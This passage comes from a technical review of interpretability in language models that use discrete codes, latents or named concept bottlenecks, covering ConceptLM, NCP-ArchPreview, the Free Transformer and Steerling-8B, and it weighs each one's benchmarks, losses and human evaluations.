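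To test readability, they asked three language models to rank the categories as explanations of each prediction. In the February 2026 version, the new method ranked best on film reviews for all four models studied. On the other two tasks, hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging similar ones, ranked best in seven of the eight combinations of task and model. However, hierarchical clustering needed much more memory. It used about 300 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and ran out of the 512 gigabytes available before reaching 300,000 tokens, while the new method needed about 50 gigabytes for 300,000.

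A revised version of the method starts from codes that are far apart and replaces codes that fall out of use. It ranked best on all three tasks for BERT, though its lead on toxic comments (an average rank of 1.72 against 1.75) is too small to mean much. The judges were also told to prefer specific explanations to general ones. Yu and colleagues had described their categories as fine-grained and those from hierarchical clustering as coarse, so this instruction probably favoured the new method.

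The same four researchers tested a related method with human participants in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The codes come from one layer of a frozen model and help rebuild the hidden states of a higher layer. The rebuilding network also receives the lower layer's original vectors, so here too some information bypasses the codes.

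In a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, these codes partly track whether the review is positive or negative. The word "entertainment" got one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. 91% of the tokens with the first code came from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second came from positive ones. This is better evidence for a meaningful change of type than anything in sparse latent typing, because the review labels show that the change in code corresponds to a change in sentiment.

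Garg and colleagues also included a control that the topic-steering experiment lacked. They compared removing the code for the most important token with removing another active code, and removing the first did more damage in eight of nine combinations. The size of the damage is harder to interpret. For one model, removing the code for the most important token cut accuracy on film reviews from about 88% to 6%. Guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so the classifier had reversed nearly all its answers rather than simply lost the information.

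For the human test, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, without seeing the sentences, and guessed whether the model had labelled each sentence positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's labels 78.2% of the time with the new method's word clouds and 54.1% with those from hierarchical clustering, which is close to chance. The model was wrong on about half of the sentences, so people could not do well just by working out the correct answer.

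That gives 266 answers for each method, but the people mostly agreed with one another, so the evidence is closer to 19 independent results. The methods differ by four or five sentences. Because people chose only between positive and negative, they could answer correctly by judging the general mood of the words, even if they couldn't say what the category was.

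## Discrete latents in large-scale pre-training

Tamkin and colleagues accepted a somewhat weaker model to get codes that people might be able to read. Several newer projects instead build discrete codes into a model from the start of pre-training to improve its performance, with much less focus on what the codes mean. The largest of these models has 8.9 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the largest model in the codebook experiments.

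### Predicting four tokens at once

In February 2026, Liu, Song and colleagues introduced ConceptLM in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. Besides the next token, the model predicts a summary of the next four tokens, which they call a concept. They expected this harder task to make the model learn more. In September, the Intern-NCP Team, a group from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University that includes some of the same researchers, scaled the idea up. Their *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes a model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens.

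NCP-ArchPreview is based on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 32 layers. The team split those layers into a 16-layer encoder and a 16-layer decoder, and put an 8-layer "Concept Module" between them. The model then works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token.
2. The model averages the hidden states of tokens 1 to 4 to get concept 1, those of tokens 5 to 8 to get concept 2, and so on.
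3. The Concept Module takes concept 1 and predicts concept 2.
4. The model adds the predicted concept 2 to the hidden states of tokens 4 to 7, from which the decoder predicts tokens 5 to 8.

Step 3 introduces the codes. A single codebook would need an enormous number of entries to cover vectors of 4,096 numbers well, so the model uses product quantisation, which cuts each vector into segments and gives each segment its own small codebook. For example, the vector (0.9, 0.3, −0.8, −0.7) can be cut in half. If each half has a codebook containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the six stored codes can form nine combinations. The nearest codes for this vector are (1, 0) for the first half and (−1, −1) for the second.

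NCP-ArchPreview uses 32 segments of 128 numbers, with 128 codes for each segment. It therefore stores only 4,096 codes, but the number of possible concepts is

128³² = (2⁷)³² = 2²²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷

To predict a concept, the Concept Module assigns a probability to each of the 128 codes in each of the 32 segments. It then averages the codes in each segment, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one, and joins the 32 averages together.

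### The three losses

The training loss is

total = next-token loss + α × concept loss + β × codebook loss

The next-token loss is the usual one. The concept loss is the squared difference between the predicted concept and the average of the four hidden states. The codebook loss is the squared difference between each segment of that average and the nearest code. It moves the codes towards the hidden states, but the training program blocks its gradient from reaching the hidden states.

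On its own, the concept loss would be minimized by a useless solution in which every hidden state is the same, making the next concept perfectly predictable. Hong (2026) proves more generally, in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, that a constant latent reduces the error in predicting the next latent to zero but makes token prediction no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. The next-token loss in NCP-ArchPreview rules out this solution because the decoder needs informative hidden states to predict words.

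The codes can still collapse even if the hidden states don't. In early experiments with ConceptLM, most inputs were assigned to the same few codes when the concept layers came before the model's first layer. Liu and colleagues fixed this by passing the codes through a small two-layer network. All the codes share this network, so an update prompted by one code can also move codes that have no inputs. With this change, nearly 100% of the codes were in use, without a diversity term in the training loss.

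Liu and colleagues also state that their codebook loss does not affect the hidden states, but their formula includes a commitment term, which would pull the hidden states towards the codes unless the implementation prevents this. The formula for NCP-ArchPreview has no such term.

### Why the concepts are hard to read as categories

There are far too many concepts to interpret them by listing the text assigned to each one. Training on 5.73 trillion tokens produces about 1.4 trillion groups of four, so nearly all of the 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible combinations of codes cannot have occurred. The model's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about 10²⁰ different four-token sequences. Specifying one of these exactly takes about 66 bits, and a combination of 32 codes can hold 224 bits. The codes could therefore give every four-token sequence its own label, so they need not group any sequences together. Liu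 and colleagues make a similar comparison for ConceptLM and count the larger concept space as an advantage, which makes sense if the aim is capability.

Reading the 4,096 individual codes is more realistic. But each code describes only 1/32 of a vector, and the segment boundaries depend on the order of the numbers in the hidden state. None of the losses trains one segment to represent, say, the topic and another the tense.

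The fixed span of four tokens causes a different problem, because the same phrase can be grouped in four ways, depending on how many tokens come before it. If each word is one token, the model divides "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope" after "star". If the phrase starts with "An", the division comes after "discovers", and "star" shares a concept with "with telescope". A concept is also an average over its group, so even if a code had a clear theme, we could not tell from it which of the four tokens was responsible. Some models have flexible boundaries, but ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview do not.

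The weighted average matters most, because the decoder never receives a discrete choice. In the earlier codebook, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), if the next concept is certain to be (0.9, 0.3), the nearest code is A, with a squared error of 0.10. A blend of 80% A and 20% B gives (0.8, 0.2), with a squared error of 0.02. The concept loss is therefore lower for the blend even though the next concept is certain, so an 80% weight on A does not mean that A has an 80% probability under the model.

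In NCP-ArchPreview, each segment has 128 numbers and 128 codes. Unless some codes are redundant, blends of them can vary in 127 independent directions out of a possible 128. The codes therefore limit the range of predictions but barely reduce their dimensionality.

During training, the Concept Module's input and prediction target are also continuous. The model assigns concepts to their nearest codes only to compute the codebook loss. So although the technical report describes the concepts as discrete, the model computes its output from the text without using any discrete category, unlike the codebook models of Tamkin and colleagues.

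### What the extra machinery gains

The first stage of training used the full 5.73 trillion tokens, and the second added 100 billion tokens of more selected text. NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo-3-7B's final first-stage loss after only 51.3% of the tokens. Here are some of the benchmark scores (GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval of programming tasks):

| | OLMo-3-7B, stage 1 | NCP-ArchPreview, stage 1 | OLMo-3-7B, stage 2 | NCP-ArchPreview, stage 2 |
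|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 benchmarks | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
| GSM8K | 39.27 | 45.26 | 79.68 | 83.02 |
| HumanEval | 27.10 | 31.38 | 49.31 | 45.62 |

The average lead shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59, and the new model fell behind on programming. The Intern-NCP Team suggests that this is because only about 10% of the second-stage data was code.

OLMo-3-7B is also a smaller model. The Concept Module adds eight layers, for a total of 40, but uses only about as much computation as two ordinary layers because it processes one concept for every four tokens. The team therefore trained ordinary OLMo models with 34 and 40 layers, using the same recipe, and compared losses over the first 200 billion tokens. NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower loss than the 34-layer model, which needs the same computation. Its loss was slightly higher than that of the 40-layer model, which has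 the same number of parameters, but it used only 34/40 = 85% of the computation. This saving is much smaller than the saving from halving the number of tokens.

Some of the saving comes from a part of NCP-ArchPreview that is separate from the concepts: extra connections that let each layer use the outputs of many earlier layers. In a version with about 1 billion parameters, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032. In a separate experiment at about 3 billion, the concept model's loss was 0.010 lower than that of an ordinary model with similar connections. The concept model used about the same computation but had 19 layers instead of 16. The comparison is rough because the two experiments averaged the loss over different parts of training, but the connections seem to matter at least as much as the concepts.

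Liu and colleagues compared ConceptLM with ContextLM, a related model that also works on groups of tokens but has no codebook, which helps show how much the codes contribute. At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on nine benchmarks and ContextLM 45.0%. An ordinary GPT-2, with two extra layers to match their size, scored 43.5%, so nearly all of the gain over GPT-2 was available without codes. At 774 million parameters, ConceptLM scored 44.0% and ContextLM 43.9%. ConceptLM's largest lead over ContextLM was 0.9 points, at 160 million parameters.

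Liu and colleagues also switched off the codebook and concept losses in a 160-million-parameter model while keeping its structure. The model averaged 39.6% with the next-token loss alone, 39.8% with only the codebook loss added, 39.5% with only the concept loss added, and 40.3% with both. The number of codes per segment hardly mattered either, as the average stayed between 40.0% and 40.4% with anything from 8 to 256 codes.

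Finally, they converted an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The converted model averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original model with the same extra training and 47.2% for a version with two extra ordinary layers. The 0.4-point improvement they highlight is over the version with extra layers, the lower-scoring of the two comparisons.

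### Use is not meaning

Neither paper examines what any code means. Liu and colleagues plot how often the model uses each code on a set of web pages, with 12 codebooks of 1,024 codes. The plot rules out collapse, but the codes could still be meaningless. They attribute ConceptLM's results on unfamiliar text to a vocabulary that stores "fundamental conceptual representations", but report no test of this.

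The Intern-NCP Team reports two experiments on whether the concepts are useful after pre-training. In the first, it froze the rest of the model and retrained only the codes and the parts that predict them, 17 million parameters in all. After training on mathematics, the average on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.56 to 34.83. LoRA, a standard retraining method, reached 33.71 with the same number of trained parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the score rose from 40.28 to 49.47, but LoRA reached 57.76.

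These parameters evidently affect the output, but the codes account for only 32 × 128 × 128, or about half a million, of the 17 million. The rest compute the probabilities. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the codes from that of the other parameters, and the team doesn't describe how any code changed.

The second experiment used a smaller "drafter" model, which speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead for the main model to check. Giving the drafter the latest concept raised the average number of tokens accepted per check from 5.93 to 6.18. According to the formula in the technical report, the drafter received the continuous average of the four hidden states, so this experiment did not involve the codes.

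A first look at NCP-ArchPreview's 4,096 codes would not be difficult. *MemCode* (2026), which uses codes to store an AI agent's memories, lists words that are unusually common for particular codes, such as "prescription" and "medicine" for code 442. A few examples prove little about the other codes, but a similar list for every NCP-ArchPreview code would at least show whether any have a theme. One could also put all the weight on a single code and see how the next four tokens change. The effect might be weak, since the decoder also receives the ordinary hidden states and a direct connection from the Concept Module's internal layers.

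### The Free Transformer

The Free Transformer (Fleuret, 2025) does make a discrete choice for each token. The paper starts from the example of a model that writes film reviews. An ordinary language model generates a review one word at a time without fixing in advance whether it will be positive, so it has to keep inferring this from the words so far. The Free Transformer can instead make a random choice first and generate the review accordingly.

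A simpler example shows why this might help. Someone tosses a coin once, calls the result 0 or 1, and writes it down repeatedly, with a 10% chance of error each time. Anyone who knows the toss can predict every digit by the same rule, which is that it matches the toss with 90% probability. Anyone who sees only the digits has to estimate the toss and update that estimate after each digit. After a single 1, the toss was 1 with 90% probability, so the next digit is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An ordinary model can learn this calculation, but it is more complicated than the fixed rule and leaves more room for error.

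The Free Transformer adds a latent with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values to each token, halfway through the network. When the model generates text, it samples the values uniformly at random, and the remaining layers use them to compute the next token. Each token gets a single value, which later layers receive directly, whereas NCP-ArchPreview uses blends.

### Letting in a little information

Random values would be useless in training because they would be unrelated to the text the model is learning to predict. Fleuret therefore trains the model as a variational autoencoder. An encoder, which shares the first half of the network and adds one layer, processes the whole training text, including the words still to be predicted. For each token it outputs 16 probabilities, one for each bit of the latent, and the training program samples the bits from them. If the latents come to represent whether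 a review is positive or negative, the encoder will assign matching values to a positive review, and the rest of the network will learn to generate positive reviews when it receives those values.

The danger is that the encoder has seen the answer. It could simply put the next token into the latent, and the model would appear to predict perfectly. It would then fail at generation, when the latent is random. The training loss therefore penalises the information in the latent:

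total = next-token loss + average over tokens of max(0, KL − κ)

KL is the divergence from uniformly random values, which here equals 16 bits minus the entropy of the latent. If every bit has a 50% chance of being 1, KL is zero and the latent contains no information about the text. If one bit is certain and the other 15 are random, KL is one bit.

Penalising all of this information could cause the opposite failure, in which the latent stays random and the model learns to ignore it. The threshold κ prevents this by exempting the first κ bits from the penalty. Reducing the KL below κ has no benefit, so the model can use all κ bits without penalty. Half a bit per token, for example, is enough to set one of the 16 bits to 1 with 89% probability and leave the rest random.

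Fleuret found that thresholds of up to 2 bits worked, but training first failed at 4 bits. The next-token loss dropped sharply during training, while benchmark performance collapsed. An ordinary model of this size has about 2.6 bits of uncertainty per token, so 4 bits are probably enough to reveal the next token.

### What the latent contained in an artificial test

Fleuret trained a small version of the model on artificial strings to see what it encodes in the latent. Each string has 64 characters, mostly underscores, with a run of eight copies of one capital letter at a random position. Exclamation marks then replace about one character in 16. A prompt at the start gives the letter, so the unknowns are the position of the run and the locations of the exclamation marks.

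Fleuret then generated groups of five strings that shared the same latent values, and looked at what stayed the same within a group:

| Free bits per token | What stayed the same |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | nothing obvious |
| 1/8 | the position of the letters, to within a few places |
| 1 | the position and most of the exclamation marks |
| 8 | nearly the whole string, which was wrong |

A rough calculation explains the order. The letters can start in 57 places, so specifying their position takes 5.8 bits, and specifying the exclamation marks takes about 22 bits. With 64 or so tokens, the four thresholds allow totals of about 1, 8, 64 and 512 bits. One bit is too few to encode the position, 8 bits can encode the position but not the marks, and 64 bits can encode both. With 512 bits, the latent can encode the whole sequence, so the model relied on it so heavily that random values produced scattered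 letters.

The test is well designed because it changes the latent inside a running model and the correct structure is known. It also somewhat supports the original idea, since the first thing the model stored was the one choice that shapes the whole string. But Fleuret judged the results by eye from a few strings per setting. The test also shows what all the latents contain together, not what any one value means. At an eighth of a bit per token, specifying the position exactly would take the latents of at least 47 tokens.

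### Benchmark results

Fleuret trained models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and finally an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with a threshold of half a bit. The encoder added about 3% to the computation. These are some of the final scores, along with averages over the last third of training, which fluctuate less:

| Benchmark | Ordinary, final | Free, final | Ordinary, average | Free, average |
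|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8 | 29.9 | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.8 | 44.0 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 72.1 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 58.3 | 57.7 | 54.9 | 54.4 |

Eight of the 16 final scores rose, by up to 4.1 points, and the other eight fell, by at most about one point. Fleuret had chosen the threshold after seeing good results on MMLU and CommonsenseQA in shorter runs, and the gains on both reappeared in the long one, which makes them more credible.

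Results from single runs can still be misleading. In the shorter runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, thresholds of a quarter, a half, one and two bits gave CommonsenseQA scores of 29.2, 45.0, 34.6 and 32.4, compared with 35.6 for the ordinary model. It is hard to see why a threshold of half a bit should score so much higher than a quarter or one bit. The gains may also come from the encoder, which supplies the latents when the model reads a prompt and can use later words of a question to inform the latents of earlier ones. The ordinary model cannot do this.

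Fleuret did not examine what the latents contain on real text, and listing the tokens that receive each value would probably reveal little. In the main run, the information in the latent stayed under half a bit per token. Each value has 16 bits, so at least 15.5 of them are noise on average, and the same token in the same sentence would usually get a different value each time. It would be better to repeat the artificial test on ordinary writing, by holding the latents fixed while the model writes several film reviews and checking whether the reviews are all positive or all negative.

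## Steerling-8B, which is given named concepts before training

With codes and latent types, people have to work out what each category means after the model has learned it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead draw up a list of named concepts first, label the training text with them, and then train a language model to use them in its predictions. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

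The researchers work for Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, so they have a commercial interest in the results. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (June 2026) announced a platform that runs on the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B.

The design is a kind of concept bottleneck, a model that scores its input on a list of human-understandable concepts and then computes its output from those scores. A classifier of film reviews, for example, might score a review on "good acting" and "dull plot" before deciding whether it is positive. Gao and colleagues explain that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it can discard useful information that the list doesn't cover. Hybrid versions add a side channel for that information. Steerling-8B is a hybrid, and it is hard to judge mainly because of what goes through its side channels.

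### Where the names come from

No suitable list existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each about 150 tokens long for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon got "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques", among others. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.
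3. They turned each distinct tag into a vector, sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters, and discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral-Small scored as incoherent.
4. Mistral-Small wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
5. They trained a smaller model, the annotator, to predict the concepts in any chunk, and ran it over the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

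There are 33,732 named concepts, including those from some short fixed lists for things like tone. People did not choose most of the concepts. Atlas also discovers categories by clustering, but it clusters text descriptions instead of a model's hidden states, and it does so before Steerling-8B is trained.

Mistral-Small also rated how relevant the labels were on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. Steerling-8B learns from the annotator's predictions on new text, which averaged 2.94. Human raters scored small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral-Small did, so its ratings of those were not unusually generous.

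### A sum that is always exact

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in hidden tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. The concept layer comes after the last ordinary layer and splits each token's final hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named part + unnamed part + remainder

The named part is the sum of the concepts' vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. Several concepts can be active at once, unlike latent types. The unnamed part works the same way, with 101,196 unlabeled concepts. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a token.

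The model scores each possible word by multiplying the hidden state by that word's vector, so the score splits into the same parts as the hidden state. If the hidden state is (3, 1) and the vector for "goal" is (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the concept "football" supplies (2, 0) of that hidden state and an unnamed concept supplies (0.5, 0.5), the remainder is also (0.5, 0.5). The three parts contribute 4, 1.5 and 1.5 to the score.

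These numbers add up to 7 because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. If "football" had supplied (0, 1.5) instead, the contributions would have been 1.5, 1.5 and 4, which also add up to 7. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, so an exact sum is not evidence that the concepts explain the prediction.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no remainder, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. They kept the remainder.

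The sum also explains only the last step, from the final hidden state to a word. It doesn't explain how the 32 layers before it arrived at "football". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### Teaching the model to use the names

Training combines the usual loss for predicting words with three others. The first, the concept loss, compares the named activations with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and not to a particular token, so the model combines its activations into one probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk:

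p(chunk) = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − activation)

If three tokens have activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. But 100 tokens with activations of 0.01 each would give 0.63. So the loss doesn't require the model to locate a concept, and faint activation across a whole passage can satisfy it almost as well as clear activation on one word.

The final concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability in every chunk would also score about 0.002.

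Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts. This means the model ranks a labelled case above an unlabelled one 96.2% of the time. The result is good evidence that the model learned the labels, though some of the score could come from ranking common concepts above rare ones.

The other two losses concern the unnamed concepts. The reconstruction loss trains them to match what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the named concepts, which also keeps the remainder small. The independence loss discourages them from repeating what the named concepts represent. Training also drops the remainder at random, 30% of the time in the later stages, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

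### The channel without names

The independence loss penalises covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together, so it misses some other relationships. If an unnamed concept were active whenever "sports" was either very strong or very weak, the covariance could be zero even though one carried information about the other. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, another language model with a concept bottleneck, which instead uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from its side channel.

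The separation also got worse in the instruction-tuned version, which is meant for chat. The independence loss fell from 1.91 after the main training to 1.55 after a further stage called mid-training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues use "concept contribution":

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

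Here each term is a contribution to a word's score, with any minus sign removed. The average was 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. It is tempting to read this as saying that named concepts explain nearly 90% of the output, but these three invented cases all have a concept contribution of 0.90:

| Named | Unnamed | Remainder | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
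| 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | 2 |

In the second case, most of the score comes from unnamed concepts. In the third, the named and unnamed parts nearly cancel, and the remainder supplies half the score. Madsen and colleagues don't report the named share separately, so readers can't tell from the headline number which case applies.

Guide Labs found that removing the remainder from the finished model only slightly affected several benchmarks, which supports the claim that the model's performance comes mostly from the two concept channels. An equally simple test would be to remove the unnamed concepts too and measure how well the model performs with the named concepts alone, but the company reports no such result.

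To interpret the unnamed concepts, Guide Labs listed the words that each one promotes most strongly and looked for a common theme (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). Some themes are clear, including British spellings, typing errors, and words for "you" in six languages. The unnamed concepts were less coherent than the named ones on a score computed from the model's own vectors, mostly 0.20 to 0.30 against 0.35 to 0.45. A language model rated both groups about equally "crisp", at 7 to 8 out of 10, and Guide Labs reports no test with people.

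To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build all 101,196 unnamed concept vectors from the same 256 directions, so many of them must overlap heavily. This also makes it less meaningful to credit one concept and not another, because different combinations of concepts could produce the same unnamed part.

### Five conditions and a concept called "sports"

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions. They also give an example of how a concept can fail: a variable named "sports" that encodes gender as well. Here is how the conditions apply to it:

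| Condition | What it requires | "Sports" that also encodes gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output | Met |
| Agreement | Its stated contribution predicts what happens if someone changes it | Met |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of change | Met, if the new activation is within the usual range |
| Interpretation | Its description accurately says what it encodes | Not met |
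| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction | Can be met |

Suppose the concept "sports" adds 0.6 to the score for "he" and subtracts 0.6 from the score for "she". Setting its activation to zero changes both scores by exactly those amounts, so the numerical explanation is correct. But someone who did this to reduce the sports content would also change the pronouns. Someone checking whether gender influenced the output would find nothing suspicious in the list of concepts.

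This failure is called concept leakage, and the training losses don't prevent it. If most of the sports articles in the training text were about men, a "sports" vector that favoured "he" would help the model predict words. The concept loss would not penalise this, because it only measures whether "sports" is active in the right chunks. Leakage might even improve coverage, since the hidden information about gender would count as a contribution from a named concept.

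Early in training, Madsen and colleagues replace the model's predicted activations with the annotator's labels, so that the exact size of an activation can't carry extra information. They do this less often as training goes on and have stopped by the end of mid-training. The replacement seems to matter, because phasing it out completely during the main training of a small model lowered the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5, as judged by Mistral-Small. But it doesn't prevent a concept's vector from acquiring a second meaning.

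One could look for the leak by giving the model pairs of match reports that differ only in whether the players are men or women, and checking whether the contribution of "sports" to other words changes. One could also check which pronouns the "sports" vector promotes. Tests like these require guessing what might have leaked, and there are 33,732 concepts to check.

A post on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect. That seems wrong for the last step, where the concepts do help produce the word scores. The "sports" example is a better version of the worry, because that concept has an effect but a misleading name.

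### Steering by name

The exact predictions also apply only to changes made in the concept layer, with everything else held fixed. In practice, Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several earlier layers, and the sum can't predict what the rest of the network will do with it. They tested this on 72 random concepts, with Mistral-Small scoring each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

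| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Mid-training therefore included training the model to respond to steering, which helped. Even so, the steered model's overall score only matched what the earlier model scored with a description of the concept in its prompt. Steering expressed the concept more strongly but considerably lowered the quality of the output.

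### Would people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a fluent name for almost any group of words. Given a cluster containing the tags "cell biology", "cell phones" and "prison cells", it might choose the name "cellular systems and structures", although the tags share only a word. A second language model might well approve the name. A person might too, because it is easier to accept a plausible name than to notice that the tags have no meaning in common.

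Madsen and colleagues designed a human study with this problem in mind. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks:

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's chunks / frequency of the word overall

If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists, for 100 concepts from across the library. They wrote their own name for each list they saw and rated how recognisable the concept was, from 1 to 5. There were 303 responses, usually three per concept, and the average rating was 3.52. The concept was rated recognisable (4 or 5) in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

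Agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This means that about 43% of the variation in ratings came from differences between concepts, and the rest came from differences between raters and noise. The raters were unanimous about whether the list was coherent for 53% of the concepts.

In the second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written. The options included names of similar but different concepts, to check that people wouldn't accept just anything:

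| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another person | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The Atlas names scored 4 or 5 in 79% of the ratings, compared with 63% for the human names. This is good evidence that Mistral-Small was usually naming something real. Its lead is less surprising given that it had seen 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, while the people had to invent names from the word lists alone.

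Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study supports their naming method in general but doesn't validate each concept. Some word lists were noisy, some concepts needed expertise that the raters may not have had, and nobody compared the names with the full source texts. The first-phase results may also not be typical of the library. Science makes up 38% of the library's concepts but only 10 of the 100 sampled, so if scientific concepts are harder for most people to recognise, the library's average would be lower.

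A more basic limit is that the study tested the library, not Steerling-8B. It showed that people could match names to words from labelled text, but not that the model's variables represent the concepts they are named after. A "sports" variable that also encoded gender could easily pass this test, because its word list would be full of sports words.

For the model itself, Madsen and colleagues used Mistral-Small to rate how well each concept's name matches the words that its vector promotes. The average score was 3.77 out of 5 after mid-training. A score of 3 means significant off-topic words and 4 means only minor noise, so the match is decent but far from perfect. Mistral-Small was also given the name before rating the words, which is an easier task that the first phase of the human study had avoided. Repeating that phase with the words from the model's own vectors would take fairly little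 work.

### What it costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The list of concepts stays the same size as the model grows, so the layer's share is 89% in a model with 10 million parameters and would fall below 1% in models much larger than Steerling-8B. Labelling the text also takes computation, but the annotator has only 0.6 billion parameters. By a rough calculation, running it over the whole corpus takes 2% or 3% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B.

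Madsen and colleagues trained next-word and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without the layer, to test whether it reduces performance. They conclude that it does so by a small amount that is the same at every scale. All four of their interpretability measures also improved with more computation.

The evidence for the fixed offset is weaker than this suggests. The computing budgets in the comparison differ by a factor of about 50, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. For next-word models, the fitted curves put the lowest achievable loss at 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it, which oddly implies that naming concepts would eventually make a model much better at predicting words. The full-sized concept list probably handicapped the smallest models instead, which is also how Madsen and colleagues explain the steeper curves.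 The curve for diffusion models with concepts did predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

They also compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
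| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version is within roughly 10% of the others' average, as the paper says, but the gap is about 26% after instruction tuning. It isn't clear how much of either gap is due to the concepts, because Steerling-8B also had less training and there is no 8-billion-parameter version without the concept layer to compare it with.

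### What a list made in advance can miss

Naming concepts before training lets anyone look up "football" in the list in advance, then check whether the trained model detects it in labelled text and try to turn it up or down by name. Two models trained on the same list would also share the same set of names, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features. However, a variable with the same name in both models could still have different extra meanings hidden in each.

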